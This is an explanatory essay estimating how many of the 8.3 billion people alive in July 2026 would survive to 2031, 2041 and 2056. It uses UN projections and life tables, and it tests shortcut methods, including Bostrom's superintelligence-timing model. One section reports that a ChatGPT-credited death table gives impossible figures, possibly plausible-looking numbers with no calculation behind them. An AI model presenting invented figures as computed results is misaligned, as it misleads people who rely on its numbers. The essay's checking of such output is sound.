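# How many people alive today would still be alive when an AI catastrophe struck

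## What is being counted, and the population data it needs

An expected death toll is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. We need both numbers to estimate the value of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which advanced AI systems kill all or much of humanity. For the number of deaths, people often use eight billion, roughly the number of people alive now. A 1% chance of human extinction then comes to 80 million expected deaths.

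All eight billion people alive today would still be alive only if the catastrophe happened today. If it happens in 2041, some of them will already have died of heart disease, cancer, accidents or old age over the preceding fifteen years or so, and well over a billion children will have been born. Births still outnumber deaths, so the world population rises while the number of today's people still living falls. A careful estimate has to count people alive today separately from those born later.

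### Who belongs to which group

The *present population* is everyone alive on the start date, 1 July 2026. For a catastrophe t years later, the *survivors* are the members of the present population who are still alive just before it strikes. They count as survivors whether or not the catastrophe then kills them. The *surviving share*, s(t), is the number of survivors divided by the present population. *People born since* are those born after the start date and alive just before the catastrophe. Together, the survivors and the people born since make up the *exposed population*, everyone whom the catastrophe could kill.

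An invented population of ten people shows how the count works. On 1 July 2026 they are 2, 9, 15, 22, 28, 34, 43, 52, 66 and 79 years old. The oldest dies in 2033. The one who was 34 dies in a road accident in 2047, and the one who was 66 dies in 2050. Six babies are born, in 2029, 2036, 2038, 2044, 2050 and 2053, and the one born in 2038 dies in 2040.

| Date | Years from start | Survivors | Surviving share | People born since | Exposed population |
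|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 July 2031 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 July 2041 | 15 | 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 July 2056 | 30 | 7 | 0.7 | 5 | 12 |

The child who lived from 2038 to 2040 is not in the table, so adding up the births between 2026 and 2056 gives six, which is one too many. The population grew from 10 to 12 even though three of the original ten died, and nobody could work out those three deaths from the totals alone.

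Which column to use depends on whose deaths matter for the question. The toll of a catastrophe that kills everyone in 2056 is seven if only people alive now count, and twelve if everyone alive at that date counts.

### Life tables

To estimate how many people alive today will still be alive at a later date, we need the chance of dying at each age, which demographers list in a *life table*. A life table normally starts with 100,000 births and gives the number still alive at each later age. The invented example below shows only the oldest ages, scaled so that 1,000 people reach 96 and nobody reaches 100.

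| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Number alive at that age | Person-years lived during the year | Remaining life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.30 | 1,000 | 850 | 1.83 |
| 97 | 0.40 | 700 | 560 | 1.40 |
| 98 | 0.50 | 420 | 315 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 210 | 105 | 0.50 |

The table is calculated from the chances of dying at each age. Of the 1,000 people aged 96, 30% die within the year, which leaves 700 at age 97. Those 700 each live the full year. The 300 who die live about half a year each, if deaths fall evenly over the year, so the group lives 700 + 150 = 850 person-years. *Remaining life expectancy* is the average number of further years that people of a given age will live. It equals the total person-years from that age to the bottom of the table, divided by the number of people alive at that age. This gives 1,830 / 1,000 = 1.83 years at age 96 and 980 / 700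 = 1.4 years at age 97.

The number alive is the most important column for counting survivors. In this table, 210 of 1,000 people aged 96 reach 99, so a 96-year-old has a 21% chance of living three more years. Demographers make the same calculation for whole age groups and call the result a *survival ratio*, the proportion of people in one age group who live to be counted in an older group a given number of years later.

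The life expectancy that newspapers quote is the last column's entry for age 0. Subtracting a person's age from it underestimates the average number of years they have left. In a population with a life expectancy of 74, a 31-year-old has more than 43 years left on average, because the 74 also includes people who died before 31.

Another complication is that death rates change. A *period life table* uses the death rates of a single year for every age. In a period table for 2026, the chance of dying at 80 is the chance that 80-year-olds face in 2026, but a child born in 2026 would turn 80 in 2106 and face that year's rates. During the pandemic, global life expectancy fell from 71.9 years in 2020 to 70.9 in 2021, then rose to 72.6 in 2022, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*, which reproduces UN figures. The 2021 figure is how long people would live on average if they faced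 2021's death rates at every age, so it doesn't imply that babies born in 2021 will die almost two years sooner than babies born in 2022.

A *cohort life table* avoids this by following people born in one year through the death rates of each later year. For someone aged 40 in 2026, it combines the 2026 rate at 40, the 2027 rate at 41 and so on, up to the 2056 rate at 70. This is the right table for counting survivors, though for people now alive most of its rates are forecasts. The choice of table makes little difference over five years but more over thirty, because demographers expect death rates to keep falling. If they do, a period table for 2026 would undercount the people still alive in 2056.

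### The UN's projections

The usual source for world population and death rates by age is the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). The Division has published the series every two to three years since 1951. The 2024 edition draws on more than 1,700 censuses and nearly 2,900 surveys, according to UN DESA (2024), the Division's parent department. For each of 237 countries and areas, it gives the population by sex and single year of age, along with births, deaths and migration.

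The Division uses what demographers call the cohort-component method. It starts with each country's population by age and sex on 1 January 1950 and moves it forward a year at a time. Death rates for each age and sex determine how many people to take out, fertility rates for women of each age determine how many babies to add, and migration moves people between countries. At every step the numbers must satisfy a balancing equation:

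P(t+n) = P(t) + B − D + NM

P(t) is the population at the start of an interval of n years, and P(t+n) is the population at its end. B and D are the births and deaths during the interval, and NM is net migration, immigrants minus emigrants. For the world as a whole NM is zero, because everyone who leaves one country enters another. The ten invented people fit the equation: 10 + 6 − 4 + 0 = 12. One of the four deaths is the child who died in 2040. World deaths in the coming decades will likewise include many people who are not yet born, so subtracting all future deaths from today's population would give too few survivors. The breakdown by age avoids this problem, since anyone aged 30 or over on 1 July 2056 must have been alive thirty years earlier.

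Estimates in the 2024 edition run up to 1 January 2024. Later figures, up to 1 January 2101, are projections, including the 2026 population from which the count starts. The UN Population Division runs probabilistic models that produce several thousand possible paths for fertility, life expectancy and migration. Its central projection, the *medium variant*, corresponds to the averages of those paths.

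Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) stresses that these are projections, not predictions. The models extend each country's past trends, which do not include an AI catastrophe, so they project the population the world would have if no such catastrophe happened. This makes them suitable for counting the people alive just before one strikes.

The 2024 edition, the twenty-eighth, seems to be the latest. In October 2026 the UN Population Division's homepage still presented it as the flagship report. On the usual schedule the next edition should come by 2027, and it will change the numbers somewhat. Our World in Data reports that the projected peak of world population moved from about 10.4 billion in 2086 in the 2022 edition to just under 10.3 billion in 2084 in the 2024 edition. New editions can also change figures for past years, because the Division revises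 its old estimates when better data come in.

### The world on 1 July 2026

The medium variant puts the present population at 8,300,678,395, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which copies the UN totals year by year. The UN gets each July figure by averaging its populations for the 1 January before and after, here those of 2026 and 2027. Only the rounded figure of about 8.3 billion is meaningful. The same series projects 8.63 billion people on 1 July 2031, 9.23 billion on 1 July 2041 and 9.88 billion on 1 July 2056. These are the exposed populations for the three dates, and each total includes both survivors from today's population and people born since.

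The population grows by 68.9 million over 2026. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* gives 7.64 deaths per thousand people for 2024. At that rate, 8.3 billion people would have about 63 million deaths in 2026, and adding the year's growth gives about 132 million births. INED's *All countries*, a table of 2026 estimates from the French institute for demographic studies, provides a rough check. Its rates for Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, where 95% of the world's people live, imply about 128 million births and 60 million deaths. That leaves about 4 million births and 3 million deaths for Northern America and Oceania, which is plausible.

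According to Statistics Times, life expectancy at birth is 73.8 years in 2026 and the median age is 31.1. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and about a tenth are 65 or over. In its key messages, the UN Population Division projects that life expectancy will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054 under the medium variant.

These world averages combine populations with very different age structures. In INED's figures, 21.4% of Europeans are 65 or over, compared with 3.8% of Africans. Europe has 11.4 deaths a year per thousand people and Africa has 7.5, even though life expectancy in Africa, at 64.4 years, is about 15 years shorter. Africans face higher death rates at most ages, but a much smaller share of them are at the ages when most people die. Because a population's overall death rate depends heavily on how old its people are, and will change as they age, survivors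 have to be counted age by age.

Births and deaths are also why the start date must stay fixed. About 360,000 babies are born and about 170,000 people die every day. With a start date of 1 July 2026, a baby born on 30 June belongs to the present population, while one born two days later belongs to the people born since. Moving the start date to 1 July 2027 would change the group of around 130 million people, although the exposed population in 2041 would stay the same. It would also shorten the interval to a catastrophe in July 2041 from fifteen years to fourteen, so the surviving share would be higher, as a fraction of a different and larger population. Estimates of deaths among "people alive today" made in 2023 and 2026 therefore cover different sets of people, and are comparable only if both use the same date.

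## Calculating how many survive to 2031, 2041 and 2056

Of the 8.3 billion people alive on 1 July 2026, about 7.99 billion (96%) should still be alive on 1 July 2031, 7.28 billion (88%) on 1 July 2041 and 6.00 billion (72%) on 1 July 2056.

We can calculate the number of survivors by applying a survival ratio to each age group, reading the survivors off a population projection, or subtracting deaths. Reading them off the projection is quickest and uses the UN's death rates for every country. The age-by-age calculation takes more work, but it shows how many people in each age group die, and we can rerun it with different death rates.

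### Age by age

For a catastrophe t years after the start date, the number of survivors is

survivors = sum over all age groups of N(a) × L(a+t) / L(a)

N(a) is the number of people in age group a on 1 July 2026. L(a) is the number of person-years that the life table's starting group lives in that age range, and L(a+t) is the same figure for the range t years older. Dividing the number of survivors by the present population gives s(t).

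The formula uses person-years because an age group contains people of different ages. In the life table below, someone who has just turned 60 has a 73% chance of reaching 75. People aged 60 to 64 are about two years older on average, so only 68% of them will be alive fifteen years later.

The starting numbers are the UN's projected population for 1 July 2026 in five-year age groups, as reproduced in Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. The three catastrophe dates are 5, 15 and 30 years later, so each age group moves exactly into an older one.

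A single simplified table for the whole world, in place of the UN's separate death rates for each country and sex, is enough to show the method. From age 5 upwards, its yearly death rate at age x is

0.0008 + 0.0232 × e^(0.09 × (x − 70))

This is the Gompertz–Makeham formula. The constant covers risks that vary little with age, such as accidents. The other term grows by about 9% with each year of age, so it doubles roughly every eight years. The formula gives a death rate of 0.24% a year at age 40 and 5.8% at age 80. It doesn't apply below age 5, so the table uses a 3.55% chance that a baby dies before its fifth birthday. That implies about 4.7 million deaths under age 5 in 2026, which fits the UN Population Division's statement that such deaths fell below 5 million in 2023.

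With these constants, the table matches the UN's 2026 figures of 63.6 million deaths worldwide and a life expectancy of 73.8 years. The L column below adds up to about 7.38 million person-years for 100,000 births, or 73.8 years each.

| Age on 1 July 2026 | People (millions) | L per 100,000 births | Five-year survival ratio | Alive on 1 July 2031 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 642.4 | 485,500 | 0.991 | 636.6 |
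| 5–9 | 667.6 | 481,200 | 0.995 | 664.6 |
| 10–14 | 689.3 | 479,000 | 0.995 | 686.0 |
| 15–19 | 666.3 | 476,700 | 0.995 | 662.8 |
| 20–24 | 629.0 | 474,200 | 0.994 | 625.2 |
| 25–29 | 605.4 | 471,300 | 0.993 | 601.1 |
| 30–34 | 595.5 | 467,900 | 0.991 | 590.1 |
| 35–39 | 604.7 | 463,700 | 0.988 | 597.6 |
| 40–44 | 553.9 | 458,200 | 0.984 | 544.9 |
| 45–49 | 491.3 | 450,700 | 0.977 | 479.9 |
| 50–54 | 462.7 | 440,200 | 0.966 | 447.0 |
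| 55–59 | 432.7 | 425,300 | 0.949 | 410.8 |
| 60–64 | 379.6 | 403,700 | 0.924 | 350.7 |
| 65–69 | 295.8 | 373,000 | 0.885 | 262.0 |
| 70–74 | 243.5 | 330,300 | 0.829 | 201.7 |
| 75–79 | 167.0 | 273,700 | 0.747 | 124.8 |
| 80–84 | 94.8 | 204,500 | 0.636 | 60.3 |
| 85–89 | 52.6 | 130,100 | 0.497 | 26.1 |
| 90–94 | 20.7 | 64,600 | 0.340 | 7.0 |
| 95 and over | 5.7 | 26,500 | 0.171 | 1.0 |
| Total | 8,300.7 | | | 7,980.2 |

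For example, the 379.6 million people now aged 60 to 64 will be 65 to 69 on 1 July 2031. Their survival ratio is 373,000 / 403,700 = 0.924, so 350.7 million of them will still be alive. On 1 July 2041 they will be 75 to 79, with a ratio of 273,700 / 403,700 = 0.678, which leaves 257 million. Multiplying the three five-year ratios up to that age, 0.924 × 0.885 × 0.829, gives the same 0.678. On 1 July 2056 they will be 90 to 94, with a ratio of 64,600 / 403,700 = 0.160, which leaves 61 million.

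The oldest group, people aged 95 and over in 2026, has no upper age limit, so it has no older group to move into. Its survivors will be 100 and over in 2031. Their survival ratio is the person-years lived after age 100 divided by those lived after age 95. In this table that is about 4,500 / 26,500, or 17%, so roughly 1 million of the 5.7 million survive.

Over longer intervals, more of today's age groups would be aged 100 or over by the end, and we have to merge them before applying the ratio. For 2041, we merge everyone now aged 85 and over. The ratio is 4,500 / 221,300, or about 2%, which leaves 1.6 million of 79 million people. For 2056, we merge everyone now aged 70 and over, of whom 2.6 million out of 584 million survive. Merging undercounts survivors slightly because it assumes the same mix of ages as in the life table. Two-thirds of people now aged 85 and over are under 90, compared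 with 59% in the table. Keeping the groups separate would add about 0.2 million survivors in 2041.

Adding up all the groups gives 7.98 billion survivors in 2031, 7.22 billion in 2041 and 5.81 billion in 2056.

### Frozen and falling death rates

We calculated those totals using 2026 death rates for every later year, as in a period life table. To allow for falling rates, we can lower every death rate in the simplified table by 0.9% a year, which raises life expectancy in 2054 to about the 77.4 years the UN Population Division projects.

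For the people now aged 60 to 64, the falling rates raise the share alive in 2041 from 68% to 70%, and the share alive in 2056 from 16% to 22%. That is 83 million people in 2056 instead of 61 million. For the whole present population the effect is smaller:

| | 1 July 2031 | 1 July 2041 | 1 July 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with 2026 rates frozen (millions) | 320 | 1,079 | 2,492 |
| Deaths with rates falling 0.9% a year (millions) | 314 | 1,021 | 2,285 |
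| Surviving share, frozen rates | 96.1% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Surviving share, falling rates | 96.2% | 87.7% | 72.5% |

The frozen table overstates deaths by 2% up to 2031, by 6% up to 2041 and by 9%, or 207 million people, up to 2056. The error grows because the projected death rates keep falling, to about 24% below their 2026 level by 2056. Over thirty years, freezing the rates lowers the estimated surviving share by about two and a half percentage points.

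A steady fall of 0.9% at every age is a simplification, because the UN projects each country's death rates separately. The simplified table is also less reliable for single age groups than for the total. For example, it overestimates deaths among children and teenagers. UN totals in *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) imply that there will be 645 million children aged 0 to 4 in 2030 and 638 million people aged 20 to 24 in 2050. Migration doesn't change the world total, so the second group are the survivors of the first, a survival rate of 98.9%. The simplified table gives about 98%.

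The simplified table with falling rates matches UN projections better at older ages. It gives about 280 million people aged 80 or over on 1 July 2036, while the UN Population Division projects 265 million by the mid-2030s. This age group is growing quickly, so a difference of a year or so in the dates could account for much of the gap.

### The shortcut

We can count the survivors without life tables. Everyone alive today who is still living on 1 July 2056 will be at least 30, and everyone born after today will be younger, so the survivors are the people aged 30 and over on that date. Likewise, the survivors in 2031 are everyone aged 5 and over, and the survivors in 2041 are everyone aged 15 and over.

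For the world as a whole, this shortcut gives exactly the same number of survivors as the UN's own calculation, because the UN has already applied its death rates to each age group in each country, and people can join the world's population only by being born. If the UN is wrong about future death rates, the shortcut will be wrong too.

With the UN's full dataset, you could calculate the number of survivors at each date by subtracting everyone younger than t from the total population. The figures below are less exact because Liu's summary gives the number of young people only up to age 24 and only for selected years, including 2030 and 2050. The missing numbers have to be interpolated, using the yearly births that Statistics Times reproduces as a guide.

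The UN projects 645 million children under 5 in 2030. The five years before July 2031 have almost the same number of births as the five years before July 2030, so the figure for 2031 is about 646 million. Subtracting these children from a world population of 8,634 million leaves 7,988 million survivors in 2031.

For 2041 we need the number of people under 15. A straight line between 1,958 million in 2030 and 1,969 million in 2050 gives 1,964 million. That is probably too high, because about 2,013 million births fall in the fifteen years before July 2041, fewer than in the fifteen years before July 2030 (2,035 million) or July 2050 (2,024 million). It is better to interpolate the proportion of those born who are still alive, which rises from 96.2% in 2030 to 97.3% in 2050. At 96.8% in 2041, there would be 1,949 million people under 15 and 7,284 million survivors. The choice of method changes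 the surviving share by only 0.2 percentage points.

The 2056 figure also needs an assumption, because the summary has no count of people under 30. Of everyone born in the twenty-five years before July 2050, 96.8% are alive at that date. Applying that percentage to the 4,009 million births between July 2026 and July 2056 gives 3,882 million people under 30, which leaves 5,996 million survivors. The true percentage could be lower because some people under 30 will have had up to five more years in which to die, or higher because death rates in childhood will have fallen. An error of half a percentage point would change the surviving share by about a quarter of a point.

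The shortcut and the age-by-age calculation with falling death rates both give 96.2% of people alive today surviving to 2031 and 87.7% to 2041. For 2056, the shortcut gives 72.2% and the age-by-age calculation gives 72.5%. The shortcut's figures are better to use because they are based on the UN's full set of death rates.

The shortcut fails for a single country or region, because people can move in. In INED's figures for 2026, the world has 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per thousand people, and the difference equals its growth rate of 8.3 per thousand. Northern America has 10.4 births and 8.9 deaths, which would give growth of 1.5 per thousand, but its population grows by 5.2. Migration supplies the other 3.7 per thousand, about 1.4 million people a year. At that rate, 22 million more people would arrive than leave over fifteen years. The shortcut would count most of them as survivors of Northern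 America's 2026 population, though they lived elsewhere in 2026.

Qatar is an extreme case. According to Visic, it has 3.17 million people in 2026, up 392% since 2000, and their median age is 33.4. At least half of them, about 1.6 million, were therefore alive in 2000, when the country's population was only about 640,000. The shortcut would give a surviving share of nearly 250%, even before counting residents aged 26 to 33. For countries that people are leaving, the shortcut gives too low a share because it counts emigrants as dead. For a single country we need the age-by-age calculation with that country's own life table.

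### The deaths account

The deaths account starts from the present population and subtracts everyone in it who dies before the catastrophe. Deaths among people born after the start date have to come out of the UN's yearly totals first:

survivors = present population − (all deaths − deaths among people born since)

In this formula "deaths among people born since" means everyone born after the start date who dies before the catastrophe.

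The yearly figures run from January to December, while the count runs from July to July. If deaths fall evenly over the year, the count should include half of those in 2026 and half of those in the final year. Statistics Times gives 63.6 million deaths for 2026 and 69.0 million for 2031, so the halves are 31.8 million and 34.5 million. The four full years in between add 264.9 million, which brings the five-year total to 331 million.

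We can find how many of those deaths to remove by subtracting the number of children still alive from the number of births. About 664.6 million babies are born between July 2026 and July 2031, and about 645.9 million of them are alive at the end, so about 18.7 million have died. INED's infant mortality rate is consistent with this. At 25.9 infant deaths per thousand births, about 17 million of these babies would die before age 1, and a smaller number of children die between ages 1 and 4.

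| | 1 July 2031 | 1 July 2041 | 1 July 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths since 1 July 2026 (millions) | 331 | 1,081 | 2,432 |
| Deaths among people born after that date (millions) | 19 | 64 | 127 |
| Deaths in the present population (millions) | 312 | 1,017 | 2,305 |
| Survivors (billions) | 7.99 | 7.28 | 6.00 |
| Surviving share, s(t) | 96.2% | 87.7% | 72.2% |

Without the correction, the estimated surviving share in 2056 would be 70.7%, 1.5 percentage points too low. The error for 2031 is only 0.2 points, because few people born after the start date will have died by then.

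The deaths account matches the shortcut exactly because both use the same estimate of how many people born after the start date are still alive, and the balancing equation then guarantees that they agree. The match is therefore not independent evidence that either is right. If the shared estimate is 10 million too high, both methods will give 10 million too few survivors. The account does check the totals. Starting with 8,301 million people, adding 4,009 million births and subtracting 2,432 million deaths gives 9,878 million, the UN's projected population for 1 July 2056.

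### Which ages the deaths come from

The totals don't show who dies, so for this we need the age-by-age calculation. With falling death rates, it gives the following results by age at the start:

| Age on 1 July 2026 | People (millions) | Alive in 2031 | Alive in 2041 | Alive in 2056 | Deaths by 2056 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 3,900 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 186 |
| 30–49 | 2,245 | 99% | 94% | 79% | 468 |
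| 50–64 | 1,275 | 95% | 79% | 38% | 785 |
| 65 and over | 880 | 78% | 38% | 4% | 845 |

People aged 65 and over make up about a tenth of the present population but account for 62% of its deaths over the first five years, 54% over fifteen years and 37% over thirty. Their share falls because so few of them are left. By 2056 only about 35 million of the original 880 million are alive, and most of the people dying then were middle-aged in 2026.

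Nearly half of the present population is under 30, and about 95% of them live to 2056. This is the main reason the surviving share is still above 70% after thirty years. A population with Europe's age structure would lose a much larger share over the same period.

The UN Population Division expects that by the late 2050s more than half of deaths worldwide will occur at age 80 or over, compared with 17% in 1995. Someone who dies at 80 in 2056 was 50 in 2026.

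### Why the losses speed up

The same method gives the surviving share for the years between the three main dates:

| Years from start | Date | Surviving share | Lost in the previous five years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 July 2026 | 100% | |
| 5 | 1 July 2031 | 96.2% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1 July 2036 | 92.2% | 4.1 |
| 15 | 1 July 2041 | 87.7% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 1 July 2046 | 82.9% | 4.8 |
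| 25 | 1 July 2051 | 77.7% | 5.2 |
| 30 | 1 July 2056 | 72.2% | 5.5 |

More of the people alive today die in each five-year period than in the one before. About 62 million die each year between 2026 and 2031, and about 91 million each year between 2051 and 2056, when the group is much smaller. Its death rate nearly doubles, from 7.7 per thousand a year in the first period to 14.7 in the last.

The death rate of the whole world rises much less, from 7.7 per thousand in 2026 to 10.0 in 2056, according to Statistics Times. This is because more than 125 million babies are born in each of those years, and after infancy they face very low death rates for decades. The present population has no new members to offset its ageing, so its youngest members will be 30 in 2056. Its median age will have risen from 31 to about 54, which is less than a thirty-year rise because the oldest people die first.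 People aged 65 and over will make up about 30% of the survivors, compared with 11% of the present population.

Falling death rates slow this only slightly. In the simplified table, a person's risk of dying from age-related causes rises by about 9% with each year of age, while medical and social progress lowers it by only 0.9% a year.

For other dates within the first thirty years, a simple formula fits all six of these shares to within a tenth of a percentage point:

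s(t) ≈ 1 − 0.00715t − 0.00007t²

For a catastrophe twelve years away, the formula gives 1 − 0.0858 − 0.0101 = 0.904, or about 90%. It isn't based on demographic theory and shouldn't be used for much later dates. It reaches zero after 79 years, in 2105, when many people who are now under 5 will still be alive, aged between 79 and 84. The real curve has to level off before it reaches zero, because once most of today's children and young adults have died, fewer people will be left and so fewer will die each year. The last people alive today will probably live into the 2130s or 2140s.

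## Checking quick estimates against the full calculation

Most people who need a surviving share will not do the full calculation. They may ask a chatbot, assume the same risk of death every year, or borrow a death rate or life table meant for something else. Here is how four such shortcuts compare with the UN-based shares:

| Method | Alive after 5 years | Alive after 15 years | Alive after 30 years | Error after 30 years (billions of survivors) |
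|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-based calculation | 96% | 88% | 72% | |
| Table from ChatGPT | 96% | 84% | 51% | −1.8 |
| Constant risk of 1 in 40 a year | 88% | 69% | 47% | −2.1 |
| 2026 crude death rate in every year | 96% | 89% | 79% | +0.6 |
| Life table of a long-lived country | 98% | 92% | 79% | +0.6 |

The ChatGPT table has no rows for 5 and 15 years, so those two figures lie on straight lines between its rows.

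### A table from ChatGPT

In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, a commenter posted a table of how many people alive today will have died by various dates and credited it to ChatGPT. The table starts from 8.23 billion people, the UN's figure for July 2025.

The UN's yearly death totals, which Statistics Times reproduces, are an upper limit for each row because they also include deaths among people born after 2025.

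| Years from 2025 | Dead, ChatGPT table | Deaths, ChatGPT table (billions) | All deaths in the world, UN (billions) | Highest possible share dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 8% |
| 20 | 25% | 2.0 | 1.48 | 18% |
| 30 | 49% | 4.0 | 2.40 | 29% |
| 40 | 74% | 6.1 | 3.42 | 42% |
| 50 | 86% | 7.1 | 4.52 | 55% |

The 10-year row is right. Every later row has more deaths among people alive today than the UN projects for the whole world, including people born later. The table adds 1.35 billion deaths between the 10-year and 20-year rows, or 135 million a year. The UN projects 74 to 86 million a year for that decade, and its highest figure for any year this century is 123 million, in 2100.

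We can also count survivors directly for 2050. Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* reports a UN projection of 9.66 billion people for that year, and Liu puts 3.25 billion of them under 25. The other 6.41 billion were already alive in 2025, so 78% of the 2025 population survives for 25 years. The ChatGPT table has only 75% alive after 20 years and 51% after 30.

The last row is the least plausible. About 3.29 billion people were under 25 in 2025, and they will be between 50 and 74 in 2075. The table leaves about 1.15 billion people alive in 2075. Even if all of them came from this group, nearly two-thirds of the group would have died. In the simplified life table used earlier, 82% of the group would still be alive at 2026 death rates.

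One possible cause is that the figures describe a middle-aged person instead of a whole population. In the simplified life table, 8% of people now aged 50 to 54 die within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 54% within 30, which is close to the first three rows. The later rows don't match, since 85% of this group die within 40 years and 99% within 50. It's also possible that ChatGPT produced plausible-looking numbers without calculating anything.

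The commenter thought it unreasonable not to care about future people, but used the table to argue what would follow if only people alive now mattered. The priority would then be to make the current generation immortal, the commenter wrote, and the best way to do that is probably to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at most tasks. If AGI took more than 50 years, most people alive now would die of ageing first, so it would have been better to rush, provided the chance of extinction was below about 50%.

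The claim about 50 years is still roughly right after the correction, because about half of today's people will have died by then. For shorter waits, the table is badly misleading. It shows half of the 2025 population dead soon after 2055, but according to the UN's totals that can't happen before about 2071. About 28% of today's people would die during a 30-year wait, compared with 49% in the table.

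### A constant yearly risk of death

Mathematical models often simplify by giving everyone the same risk of death in every year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does this to work out when launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would be best for people who already exist. In his model, a launch might kill everyone, but if it goes well, medicine improves so much that people live another 1,400 years on average.

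Before the launch, Bostrom assumes an average remaining life of 40 years. He gets this by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy and rounding the result "for simplicity". His Appendix A turns it into a constant *hazard*, the rate at which people die at any moment, of

m₀ = 1/40 = 0.025 a year

The share still alive after t years is then e^(−t/40), which is 88% after 5 years, 69% after 15 and 47% after 30. At this rate, about 205 million people alive today would die in the first year, or 560,000 a day. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom gives the actual number of deaths as 170,000 a day.

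So many early deaths result from assuming that the risk of dying never changes with age, not from the average of 40 years itself. Under this constant hazard, a child of 8 and a woman of 80 are equally likely to die this year, and some people live impossibly long. After 100 years, 8% of the present population would still be alive, or about 680 million people, all of them over 100. Visic puts the number of people aged 100 or over today at 0.67 million. Because the survivors live so long, the average can stay at 40 only if many others die early. In reality, most people alive now are young enough to face a low risk for decades, and their deaths come later and closer together.

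No single constant hazard matches all the UN-based shares. It would have to be 0.8% a year for a catastrophe 5 years away, 0.9% for 15 years and 1.1% for 30 years. A constant hazard of 1.1% also implies an average remaining life of about 92 years, which is far too long.

Bostrom calls his starting model "very simple", and for the main result the error makes no difference. He compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

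(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Only the average remaining life enters the calculation, so it doesn't matter when the deaths happen.

The timing of deaths does matter when Bostrom asks how long to wait for safer AI, since people die during the wait. His formula for the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, r is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk, and m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, so r is 0.105. The formula then gives a best wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19%. If we replace m₀ with the present population's actual death rate, which rises from about 0.7% a year now to 1.1% after sixteen years, the best wait is about 16.5 years and the risk at launch is 9%. Fewer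 people die during the wait than the constant hazard implies, so it is better to wait longer for a lower risk.

The effect is smaller in Bostrom's more detailed models. If future years count for 3% less with each year of delay, and life after a successful launch is twice as good, the wait in this example rises from 6.7 years to 10.5. He also tests a drop in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 once AGI is available but before anyone deploys it, a much bigger cut than the correction here. The best pauses become longer, "but not dramatically so", partly because he assumes that safety work progresses fastest in the first months after AGI arrives.

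So the constant hazard makes the waiting times in Bostrom's simplest timing model too short, by seven years in this example, but it doesn't undermine his claim that people alive now could gain from accepting a high risk. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Today's death rate in every year

The world's *crude death rate* in 2026 is 7.67 deaths per thousand people per year, according to Statistics Times. If today's population lost 0.767% of its surviving members each year, 96.2% would be alive after 5 years, 89.1% after 15 and 79.4% after 30.

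The first figure agrees with the UN-based share to a tenth of a percentage point. The 2041 figure is too high by about 110 million people and the 2056 figure by about 590 million.

This estimate also assumes a constant yearly risk of death, but it starts from the right number of deaths. It goes wrong by keeping that rate fixed, because the present population's real death rate rises as its members age. If the 2026 rate never changed, 46% of people alive today would still be living in 2126.

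Applying the UN's projected world death rate for each year in turn gives a surviving share of 76.8% after 30 years. This is still more than four percentage points too high, because the projected rates include people born after 2026, who lower them.

### One country's life table

Applying one rich country's life table to the whole world accounts for ageing but uses the wrong death rates.

Halving every death rate in the simplified world table shows the size of the error. At age 22, the yearly risk of death falls from 0.11% to about 0.055%, which is within Bostrom's range of 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, so this is a reasonable stand-in. Life expectancy in the halved table is between 83 and 84 years, compared with 79.6 for Europe as a whole in INED's figures.

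Halving the death rates turns each survival ratio into roughly its square root. For people now aged 60 to 64, the chance of living another fifteen years rises from 68% to 82%. Across the present population, about 98% would be alive after 5 years, 92% after 15 and 79% after 30, even with no further fall in death rates. The 30-year figure overstates the number of survivors in 2056 by about 550 million. The error would be larger if we also let death rates fall.

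A rich region's crude death rate reflects an older population than the world's. Applying Europe's rate of 11.4 deaths per thousand to the world every year leaves 94% of people alive after 5 years, 84% after 15 and 71% after 30. The 30-year figure is, by coincidence, only about a percentage point too low. The rate is too high for the world in 2026 and too low for the survivors of today's population in 2056, and the two errors nearly cancel.

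### Three quick checks

A reader can test most estimates in a minute without a life table.

One way to check a quick estimate is to convert it to deaths per year, by multiplying the share that dies by 8.3 billion and dividing by the number of years. About 64 million people now die each year, so an estimate for the next five years should come out close to that. The average for the present population rises to about 68 million a year over fifteen years and 77 million over thirty, whereas the ChatGPT table implies more than 130 million a year over thirty. Over five years, Bostrom's constant hazard gives 195 million a year, and the long-lived country's life table gives only 34 million.

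People who are now under 30 and will still be alive in thirty years should make up about 45% of the present population. Subtracting that 45% from any estimate of the total share still alive in thirty years gives the share who are now 30 or over. With a constant hazard of 1 in 40 a year, this older group's share is only two or three percentage points, so about 95% of them would have to die by 2056, including most of today's 30-year-olds, who would be only 60.

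Over the next thirty years, the share of today's population still alive should fall by more in the last five years (5.5 percentage points) than in the first five (3.8 points). An estimate that assumes the same percentage of the remaining people dies every year must show the loss shrinking, because fewer people are left each time. With the 2026 crude death rate, the five-year loss shrinks from 3.8 points to 3.1, and with a hazard of 1 in 40 it shrinks from 11.8 to 6.3.

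## Adding the people born before the catastrophe

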